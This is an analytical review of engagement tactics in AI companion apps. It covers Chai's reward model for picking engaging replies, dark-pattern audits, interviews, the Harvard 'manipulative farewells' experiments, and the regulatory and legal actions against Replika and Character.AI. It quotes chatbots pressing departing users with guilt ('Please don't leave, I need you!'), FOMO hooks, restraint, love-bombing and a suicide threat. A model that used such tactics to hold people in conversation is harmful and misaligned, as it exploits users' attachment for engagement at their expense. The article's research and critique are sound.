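# AI companions and emotional manipulation: engagement tactics in Replika, Character.AI and similar apps

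## How companion apps work and how they keep users talking

AI companion apps are programs whose chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a confidant. In Replika, which dates from 2017, each user shapes a single companion with a face, a wardrobe and an animated room. Character.AI offers a large catalogue of characters, the personalities that companion chatbots play, and many of them are made by users. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are similar. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes these products from general assistants such as ChatGPT on the grounds that a companion keeps its character and its record of past conversations and the relationship continues, while an assistant's session ends after it answers a question. The distinction is not strict in practice, since some people also have romances with ChatGPT.

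The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. A third used them for social purposes such as practising conversation, emotional support or romance.

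Figures for individual apps are less complete. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, according to a sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed in a bankruptcy court in October 2026. The company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025 and later stopped offering it to them. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that Adams did not specify whether the average dates from before or after these changes. The user base has shrunk since February 2025, when PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put it at 20 million. Talkie had more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026, according to 中华网's *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a market round-up on a Chinese news portal that is closer to publicity than to reporting.

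### Where the money comes from

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls. Adams reports that its subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026 and advertising, introduced only in mid-2025, another $2.5 million. Other apps rely on small purchases. All five that Rauh and colleagues examined sell a virtual currency, which users spend on clothes for the character or on more and better generated content.

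How much a companion app gains from longer conversations depends on how it makes money. Apps funded by advertising generally earn more the longer users talk, because they can show more ads. The benefit is less clear with a flat subscription, because every message adds to the company's computing costs, a point that PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) makes about the business as a whole. A subscriber who chats for four hours a day costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, but pays the same. A subscription business mainly needs people not to cancel. Apps that cap free messages also benefit from long, absorbing conversations, because these bring users to the point where they must pay to continue.

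None of this made Character.AI profitable. In August it had revenue of $5.3 million, about 44 cents per monthly user, but its operating loss was $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing made up 45% of its costs. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports from the filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

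### How a reply comes about

When a user sends a message, the app adds it to a longer text and sends that text to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing to predict which words come next. The text begins with a description of the character's name, temperament, backstory and way of speaking. It then usually includes stored memories, or notes the software kept from earlier chats, followed by the most recent part of the conversation. The model continues the text in the character's voice. Some systems generate several replies and send only the one that scores best. The chat is part of an ordinary app interface with notifications, levels, a shop and a subscription page.

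Pressure to stay can enter at almost any of these steps, and for quite different reasons.

A character's description shapes the messages the model writes. If the description calls for a jealous boyfriend, the model will write a jealous boyfriend's lines, including ones telling the user not to go out tonight. An employee may write the description, but on many apps another user does. Linky, one of the apps in Rauh and colleagues' sample, has a category of "Yandere" characters, a term from Japanese fiction for lovers whose devotion turns possessive and violent. A Linky user can receive a clinging message that no one at the company wrote, although the company chose to offer the category.

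A model's training text can have a similar effect. Developers at Chai found that ordinary dialogue data produced bland chatbots, so they trained theirs further on novels and other literature, which contain many characters who beg others not to leave. Memory is less manipulative in itself, and users complain bitterly when a companion forgets things. But when a chatbot brings up something the user mentioned weeks ago, it also feels more like a person, which makes leaving feel more unkind.

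Only designers can make some of the choices that keep users talking, such as when the app sends a notification and what a user has to do to reach the next level. Training on user behaviour can also produce pressure to keep talking that nobody wrote.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether an app's interface or its model makes a character seem humanlike. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 cases in which an app presented its character as more humanlike than they considered usual, for instance as hungry or in love. They traced 67 cases to the interface and 84 to text or images from the model, but could not work out how much each had contributed to the other 20.

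### Training on engagement: the Chai experiments

The most detailed public account of engagement-based training comes from the company behind Chai. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) states the aim of building a chatbot that keeps people talking and brings them back. Engagement here means how much people use a product, whether measured in messages, minutes or return visits.

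The researchers labelled each chatbot reply in 50 million partial conversations from the app by what the user did next, so they needed no human graders. In the main version, a reply counted as engaging (*y* = 1) if the user sent at least *K* more messages, and as not engaging (*y* = 0) otherwise. They tried values of *K* from 1 to 8, and 2 worked best. A second kind of label counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to ask for a different one.

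With these labels they trained a small separate model, called a reward model, to estimate for any reply *r*

*R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *r*, the conversation so far),

which is the probability that this reply, at this point, will count as engaging. When a user wrote something, the main chatbot generated four candidates and the app displayed the one with the highest *R*. The main model's own weights stayed as they were, so the chatbot did not learn to be more engaging. The reward model picked the most engaging of the things it would have produced anyway.

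Irvine and colleagues checked this with A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of real users different versions of a product. One test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models with a version that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
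| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 users in 100 came back on day 30 before, a rise of 30.3% would mean about 13. The margins of error on the return figures are about 4.5 points either way, so the differences between the first row and the other two are probably real. The model optimized only for conversation length had the longest conversations of the three but the smallest gain in retention. Optimizing for replies that users did not want to replace barely lengthened the chats but produced twice that gain. Stretching every chat would therefore be a poor strategy for a company that cares mainly about subscriptions.

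The abstract reports a larger effect, with conversations up to 70% longer. I would not rely on that figure, because the highest one in the body of the paper is 54%, and part of that increase came from switching to a differently trained chatbot. The text is also visibly a draft, with "X" in place of some numbers.

Nobody measured the content of the winning replies. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer because they find the chatbot captivating, which must often be true. But the label is the same whether a user stays because the story is good or because the character has just become upset. If a guilt-inducing line tends to draw two more messages, the reward model will learn to favour it, without anyone at the company having decided that it should. The experiments don't show whether this happened at Chai. One result hints that the replies users like best may not be the ones that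 keep them talking. A reward model that predicted top marks in Chai's four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. However, 84% of all ratings were already top marks, so they gave the model little to learn from.

The experiments are evidence about only one company in its early years, and the chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that is tiny by current standards. Irvine and colleagues said they planned to retrain the chatbot itself on the latest conversations in a continuing loop. It is unclear from their paper whether Chai did so, or whether its competitors copied the method. Character.AI has since stopped developing its own models, PYMNTS reported, although a company can still tune or filter a model that others built. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*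 that AI companies rarely define addiction in measurable terms or monitor it on their platforms. If so, a system of this kind could increase unhealthy use along with healthy use, and no one could tell them apart in the data.

### Dark patterns in five apps

An app's interface is easier to inspect than its training, because anyone can install the app. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues inspected the interfaces of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose these five from a list of over 130 apps as the most widely used ones that centre on a simulated relationship and let users customise the character.

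The researchers looked for dark patterns, which they defined, following Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, as interfaces that alter users' choices or manipulate the flow of information in ways that benefit the designer at the expense of users' welfare. The designer need not have intended this, so their count can include unintentional patterns. The count also depends on the researchers' own judgement of users' welfare, which they made by looking at screens.

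The researchers went through each app three times with a script. On the first pass, a researcher opened an account and created a character. The second pass covered everything available without paying. On the third, the researcher bought some virtual currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. The researchers also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. The whole team annotated the recordings of the first pass. For the other two passes, a pair of researchers annotated each app independently and then compared notes.

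| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

"Information flow" covers false, missing or delayed information, such as a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. "Choice architecture" is about how the app presents options. (The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, published a finer taxonomy in May 2026, with 37 patterns.)

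Much of this has little to do with companionship. Over half of the choice-architecture cases were lopsided presentation, typically a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", which is also common in free mobile games. The annotators were least sure about the "other" column, where they disagreed on 11 of the 89 cases, often over whether an advert or a reward for inviting friends was a dark pattern or just marketing.

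Other tactics depend on the user's relationship with the character. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, certain actions raise the user's relationship level with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. It also gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on. Paradot told users that the character was forming memories of their conversations, and tapping to view those memories opened a pitch for a paid upgrade. Replika shows the user's own companion in the background of the subscription screen. When the researchers told the chatbots that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the chatbots replied with sadness or asked why. Researchers at Harvard Business School have studied this kind of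 reply in experiments.

Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps to see whether users noticed any of this. For dark patterns, they searched the 4,432 negative reviews, took the 20 per app that most resembled a description of each behaviour, and counted how many were about it. The average was about 6 in 20 for both information flow and choice architecture, compared with nearly 14 in 20 for crashes, bugs and poor output. I read this as weak support at best. People seldom complain about a trick they have not noticed. The search was also likely to miss complaints, because reviewers rarely use terms like "choice architecture".

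The walk-throughs also reproduce only a new user's first hours, before any attachment has formed. They show that the features exist, but not whether the features work on anyone.

### What people in these relationships report

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Each interview lasted about an hour. Thirteen participants also supplied excerpts from their chats, so part of the evidence does not rely on memory. Chen and Hiniker sort the chatbots' behaviour into three groups.

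One engagement tactic has been called "manufacturing intimacy". One woman's companion took her to an imaginary playground, told her she was the most important person in his life and more or less proposed. Other users described companions that insisted they were real or agreed with everything the users said.

The second is "fostering co-dependency", where the chatbot presents itself as needing the user or keeps asking for more. When a man said he was tired of studying, the chatbot replied that he might "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. He stopped talking about his studies and asked what the worry was about.

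The harshest group, "violating relational boundaries," includes jealousy, unwanted sexual content and provoked quarrels. One participant's AI boyfriend would angrily "block" her after an argument. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. In the most extreme case, a character threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Another user had written the character, basing it on a figure with a mental illness from a novel the woman did not know.

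Chen and Hiniker derive the term *relationship-based deceptive patterns* from this material. It describes designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" in ways that benefit the product and harm the user. The idea is older than chatbots, and they give the example of dialogue boxes that imply the user is letting someone down by clicking "no".

Sixteen people are enough to establish that these things happen, but not how often they happen or which app is worst. The excerpts make the accounts hard to explain by faulty memory. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, and let participants choose which passages to share. Both the recruitment and the choice of passages probably favoured dramatic cases. Some participants also had good experiences. One man thought the $40 he paid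 was worth it because his companion talked with him about being autistic, which his family did not understand.

Chen and Hiniker go further and conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". I think this goes beyond their evidence, since users cannot see why a chatbot wrote what it did. The claim also fits poorly with the products involved, because six of the 16 participants had their relationships with general chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). The man whose studies came up was using ChatGPT. A model trained on many love stories and asked to play a girlfriend may well produce a worried one without any companion company having tuned it to do so. The blocked boyfriend and the message limit look more like a business decision, but even there the model could have produced the quarrel without such tuning, and the limit could have been part of the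 app's ordinary pricing.

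## The Harvard study of what companions say when users leave

Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, of the Ethical Intelligence Lab at Harvard Business School, counted how often companion apps press departing users to stay and tested whether the pressure works. They call such replies "manipulative farewells" in their working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), though not everyone would call every reply they counted manipulative.

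The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since users can simply close the app. In three sets of real conversations, 23.2%, 11.5% and 11.8% contained a goodbye. Goodbyes were more common after long chats. On some apps, users said goodbye after more than half of these longer conversations, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to leave. But most conversations end without one, so the app's replies to goodbyes can affect only a minority of sessions.

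### The audit of six apps

The researchers then collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, opening with a casual question or comment and keeping up the conversation for four rounds of messages. The researchers then sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's answer. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app's memory of one chat would not affect the next. In the abstract, they describe these as "1,200 real farewells", although no real users took part in the conversations.

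Two of the researchers read the replies, drew up six categories from them and sorted the replies independently, with almost perfect agreement. The example below of the rarest tactic comes from msg global's *The manipulative tactics of AI Chatbots and the risks for companies* (2025), a summary by Kaan-Uğuralp's employer.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
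| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| FOMO hook (fear of missing out) | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | A question about the user's favourite bubble tea | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107% because some replies combined tactics. The largest category, premature exit, is also the mildest, since friends often say "leaving already?" to each other. Excluding it would lower the overall rate by about a third.

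That rate varied widely between apps. PolyBuzz produced manipulative farewells 59% of the time and Talkie 57%, followed by Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, or 374 replies out of 1,000. With Flourish included, it would be 31%. Some press reports give 43%, which appears to come from the paper's first version. The counts for each app support 37.4%, although the closing discussion still has the phrase "nearly half", probably left over from the earlier version.

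De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as evidence that manipulative design is not inevitable, and the absence of manipulation in its responses to 200 goodbyes supports that. They also suggest that the difference comes from whether an app is designed for wellness or retention. One app isn't enough to establish this, because Flourish may also differ from the others in its model and its characters.

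On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen. If many popular characters are possessive boyfriends, a reply in which one grabs the user's arm may be role-play that its writer intended. The high rates would then partly reflect which characters an app's users like and which ones the company shows them. That can't be the whole explanation, since Character.AI has a similar catalogue and less than half of PolyBuzz's rate.

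Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though the company published its method for selecting replies that keep people talking. This counts against the idea that training on engagement is the main cause. However, the researchers accessed Chai through its programming interface, and it is unclear whether those replies went through the same selection as replies in the app.

### The experiment behind "14 times"

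To test whether such replies change what people do, the researchers built their own companion, "Jessie", on GPT-4. They recruited participants from an online platform for paid studies, with 1,161 remaining after exclusions. Each received $3 to chat with Jessie for 15 minutes. Participants then saw a pop-up saying that the required time was over and that they would now send a farewell. They chose and sent one of three ready-made goodbyes.

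The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups, which determined Jessie's answer. The control group got "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." The other five groups each got a line modelled on one of the tactics from the audit. Participants could then click "End Conversation" or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time but did not know this in advance.

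| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Seconds in the chat | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.23 | 15.9 | 2.5 |
| FOMO hook | 3.60 | 97.8 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63.3 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55.1 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43.1 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 41.7 | 9.9 |

These are averages per person after the goodbye. All five tactics beat the control on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The experiment did not test the sixth tactic, which was ignoring the goodbye, although the Harvard Gazette article says all six worked.

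The paper's famous "14x more" figure comes from the second row, where people who got the FOMO hook sent 3.60 further messages and the control group sent 0.23. That is about 15.7 times as many, so the paper seems to count the increase over the control, which is 14.7 times the control's figure. The figure applies only to messages and only to the FOMO hook. msg global applies it to words, but the FOMO group wrote about seven times as many words as the control group and stayed about six times as long. People who got the other four tactics sent between four and seven times as many messages as the control group.

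The ratio is also large because the control group did almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective line added between three and four messages and about 82 seconds. The guilt-inducing line ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") added less than one message and about 26 seconds. If these effects carried over unchanged to the five apps, the mix of tactics in the audit would add roughly 15 seconds to the average goodbye. That is very little compared with the hours some people spend with companions, though people attached to a companion might react more strongly than the people who chatted with Jessie did.

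The comparison has another weakness, which matters most for the FOMO hook. The control reply ends the conversation, while the hook is "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and users have to write back to find out what that thing is. Part of the effect may therefore come from the unfinished exchange rather than any emotional appeal. An ordinary open question, such as whether Jessie should save the chat, would have been a useful second control, but the experiment did not include one.

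### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether a reply raised a certain feeling and whether people with more of that feeling also stayed longer.

Curiosity accounted for part of the FOMO hook's effect on messages, words and time, but with the guilt-inducing line it was associated with less engagement. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. This evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the lines themselves had an effect, because the researchers did not assign feelings at random and participants rated them from memory after they had stayed or left.

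The researchers coded 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Polite replies made up 42.8%, curious ones 30.5% and negative ones 14.8%, and a conversation could fall into several categories. Everyone in the FOMO group showed curiosity, typically with a reply like "Sure what is it?" The restraint line drew the most hostility, including "weirdo..." and "Are you threatening me?" After the guilt-inducing line, over half of the replies were polite. One participant whom Jessie kept begging to stay answered, "You have been more than enough".

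Much of what the experiment counts as engagement is users saying goodbye a second time. De Freitas and colleagues see this as a chance for the app to hook the user again, which is plausible, but with most of the tactics, users seem to have been trying to leave politely. Politeness may well have been a main cause of the extra messages, but the mediation analysis could not detect it because the questionnaire didn't measure it.

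The finding about enjoyment is the authors' answer to an obvious objection, that people stayed because they were having a good time. A second experiment, with 1,160 people in a sample representative of US adults, gives that answer firmer support. It compared only the FOMO hook and a neutral farewell. After a 15-minute chat, people who got the hook rated their curiosity at 67.7 out of 100 and the control group at 52.5. Expected enjoyment was practically the same in both groups, at 56.8 and 57.7. The hook made people want to know what came next without making them expect more fun. (It does not follow that they disliked staying, since both groups were mildly positive.)

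This second experiment mainly tested whether the hook works without an established relationship. Half of the participants chatted with Jessie for 5 minutes and half for 15. The hook worked in both groups, and the length of the chat made no detectable difference. "No one should feel like they're immune to this," De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette. That goes too far, because group averages can differ even if many people leave immediately. The comparison is also weak evidence about long relationships, since 15 minutes with a stranger is still far from two years with a companion. The researchers acknowledge that deeper bonds could strengthen appeals to guilt.

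### What the tactics cost companies

A third experiment tested whether these replies might backfire on the companies. The 1,137 participants read a short exchange on an imaginary app called Companiona, in which a user says "I'm going to head off now" and the companion answers. Their ratings afterward included churn intent, or how likely they would be to give up the app.

The researchers changed the control reply to a flat "Okay. That's all for now", in case the warmth of the earlier one had affected the results. Churn intent was 45.6 out of 100 after this reply. It rose to 73.8 after the restraint line, 70.0 after the guilt-inducing line and 60.2 after the line pressuring users to respond. It was 43.0 after the FOMO hook and 47.9 after the premature exit line, and neither differed from the control by enough to rule out chance. Intentions to warn other people about the app followed the same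 pattern. Readers also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit after the restraint and guilt-inducing lines, though the averages stayed well below the midpoint of the scale.

In these experiments, the tactic that kept people longest did the company no measurable harm. The guilt-inducing line kept them for the least time and was among the most damaging. A company that acted on results like these would stop using guilt and keep using the more effective tactic.

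It is less clear whether people notice the hook. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. But readers in the third experiment rated all five tactics, including the FOMO hook, as more manipulative than the control. They seem to have noticed some manipulation but not minded it enough to want to leave. Reading about a companion and answering questions on manipulation may have made them more alert to it.

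Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an announcement for an April talk, mentions the team's new finding that curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they perceive manipulative intent. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) repeats this in announcing an August talk. Neither announcement gives numbers. If the result holds, recognizing manipulation offers some protection even against messages that exploit curiosity.

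### From paid strangers to real users

The experiments show that one line of text can change what people do in the next minute or two. Random assignment makes that conclusion solid, and the second experiment reproduced the result for the FOMO hook. What happens on the apps themselves is less certain.

The people who chatted with Jessie were doing a paid task and said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, so some of them may not have wanted to leave. This could bias the result in either direction. A worker on a flat fee has a reason to move on quickly, while a conscientious one may feel that answering Jessie is part of the job. The participants also had no history with Jessie, whereas many users of Replika or Character.AI chose their companion and know its habits. Someone who has read "don't go" every evening for a year may no longer react to it, or may feel it more strongly.

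None of the experiments followed anyone beyond the session. They measured churn intent by asking people about an imaginary app, and no one checked whether users of a real app leave after being pressed to stay. Other research covers longer periods but not goodbyes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chat logs and found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. This is a correlation and may not be causal, because people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to be having a romantic one.

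The paper doesn't establish why the chatbots plead with users to stay. It lists model training, developers' instructions and unplanned side effects as possible causes, and leaves open whether designers know how common these replies are. According to msg global, De Freitas stresses that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing. This is in tension with the paper's statement that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells. The audit found the replies after only four rounds of conversation, so they don't depend on a long relationship and are part of the product's normal behaviour, though not necessarily by design.

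No other group appears to have published a direct replication. Rauh and colleagues came closest to a second audit when they checked how companions reply to goodbyes, but they did not measure whether those replies kept users in the conversation, and only Replika was in both studies.

### Why guilt might work better on attached users

In the first experiment, the guilt-inducing line was the weakest of the five, and participants' guilt explained none of its effect. The researchers had half expected this, because guilt usually arises between people who are already close. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) explains why the result might differ for real users.

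His argument starts from attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A person who is attached to someone tries to stay near them, suffers when they are apart, turns to them for comfort and draws confidence from them. De Freitas finds signs of all four in users of companion apps, though he considers the evidence for the last one tentative. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology in the survey, and only a pet ranked higher.

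A second set of motives, which psychologists call the caregiving system, makes people want to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A favourite jacket never asks for comfort, and a celebrity does not ask a particular fan for it, but a companion can. When it says it will suffer if the user goes, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to be in need. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

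Two predictions follow, neither of which De Freitas tests in the paper. First, if researchers made people more attached to a companion, for instance through repeated chats or by exchanging confidences, its displays of distress should keep them in the chat longer. Second, where companion use replaces time with other people, guilt and a sense of responsibility towards the companion should explain part of the shift, even after researchers account for the comfort it provides.

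The first prediction matters more for judging the Harvard experiments. If it is right, the experiments underestimate the effect of guilt appeals on the people most exposed to them, and the ranking of tactics could change. The co-dependency that Chen and Hiniker describe from their interviews is consistent with this prediction. But attachment could also make guilt appeals weaker, because someone who knows a companion well may trust that it will still be there the next day, whatever it says, and log off without much guilt.

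## The complaints against Replika and the lawsuits against Character.AI

No court or regulator has yet ruled that a companion's emotional appeals were themselves unlawful manipulation. Campaigners, families and a US state have made that accusation, but so far the disputes have been settled, decided on other legal grounds or left undecided. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which an app maker compiled from court dockets and attorneys general's websites, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026.

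### The complaint to the FTC about Replika

In January 2025, three US advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The groups' accusations concerned how Luka advertises Replika and what the app does to its users.

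The allegations about advertising are easier to check. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot*, Luka's ads promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical study had confirmed and made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The groups also allege that the ads misstated scientific research and carried testimonials from nonexistent users, with real people's social media handles attached to make them look genuine. Several ads allegedly addressed teenagers, although Replika is meant for adults. An investigator could settle much of this by reading the studies and asking Luka to identify the people in the testimonials.

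The groups also allege that Replika's design makes users emotionally dependent. They argue that Luka makes its chatbots as human-like as possible and so deceives people into unhealthy attachments to a commercial product, which harms their mental health, finances and other relationships. Encode called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users". *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) gives the most concrete examples. Companions allegedly send blurred "romantic" images, and users who tap on them get an offer to buy the premium version. Companions also allegedly bring up the premium version at emotionally or sexually charged points in a conversation.

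Sam Hiner, head of the Young People's Alliance, accuses the chatbots of "love-bombing" new users with intimate messages. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika chatbots gave users presents and started conversations about confessing love, and some users became attached in as little as two weeks. This is evidence that attachment can form quickly, but not that it does harm or that Luka planned it. The blurred image is stronger evidence of intention, because a language model does not build a payment screen by itself. Even so, it mainly shows that Luka wanted to sell subscriptions, not that it wanted users to become dependent.

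Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. In 2024, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, answered earlier criticism of Replika by telling the Washington Post that nobody can account for everything people say in chat, and that better technology had brought a lot of progress. That is a fair reply to complaints about strange or harmful messages, but it does not explain an upgrade offer that appears when a user taps on a picture.

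The FTC appears to have taken no public action against Luka since. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote in a 2024 statement on targeted advertising that regulators should "avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". A case based mainly on users' feelings might therefore not have appealed to him.

Under his chairmanship, though, the FTC did open a wider inquiry. In September 2025 it voted unanimously to order seven companies to report on their companion chatbots (The Washington Times, 2025). The seven included Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, but not Luka. In its covering letter, the FTC (2025) asked how the companies "monetize user engagement", how they approve characters and how they monitor for harm before and after release. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) set a deadline of 45 days. Such an order collects information and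 does not accuse the recipient of breaking the law, but it covers records that outside researchers cannot see, including any that track what keeps users talking.

A few weeks earlier, in August 2025, 44 attorneys general had sent a warning to Luka, Character Technologies and other AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) describes the warning as being about sexualised conversations with children, not pressure to keep chatting.

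### Italy's block and fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further against Replika than any US agency. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Its legal grounds were data protection and age checks, but it also warned that a "virtual friend" that affects people's moods could bring greater risks for children and emotionally vulnerable adults.

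The authority identified narrower breaches. Replika did not check users' ages and told users too little about what happened to their data. The authority also rejected the argument that a contract with users could justify processing their data, because children cannot validly enter into such a contract under Italian law.

In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the block the company had not identified a proper legal basis for its data processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, even though it claimed to exclude minors. The age checks Luka added later still had flaws. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how the company handles personal data when training its model.

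None of these findings depended on how Replika responded when users said goodbye. On the same grounds, a companion that begs adults to stay could be lawful if its maker keeps children out, has a legal basis for using users' data and explains that use properly.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known case against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the app had caused the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She sued Character Technologies, Google, its parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher of the same surname).

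Much of her complaint was about emotional design. Garcia accused the company of programming its chatbots to pass as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which retraces her allegations, Sewell's parents saw him withdraw within a month or two of starting to use the app. A character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones* allegedly had sexual conversations with him and encouraged him to engage only with it. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character, and that they both became depressed when they were apart. This account closely resembles the co-dependency that Chen and Hiniker's participants described, but no court tested it or the claim that the app caused his death.

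The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. In deciding such a request, a US judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would give the plaintiff a valid claim. Conway let most of the case go ahead in an order she signed on 20 May 2025 (lawyers usually date it 21 May).

One dispute was over whether an app is a product. If it is, product liability law can make the company that designed it pay for harm from a design defect even if the company took reasonable care. The law developed around physical goods, and US courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. For example, a reader harmed by following a book's advice generally cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product.

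Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", Moen reports. Her examples were the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems, which a court can judge without ruling on the ideas in any conversation.

A manipulative farewell is much harder to classify as expression or as a defect. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is plainly an expression within the app, and if it comes from a clingy character that another user wrote, it is hard to call it a fault in the software. But if a company uses a reward model to pick whichever reply keeps people talking, as Chai did, a plaintiff could argue that the selection method is the defect and the pleading is only its result. Conway did not have to choose between these views.

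The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. However, she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the app to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects, but in her view they had not explained why words that a language model strings together count as speech. She did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the point again with fuller evidence.

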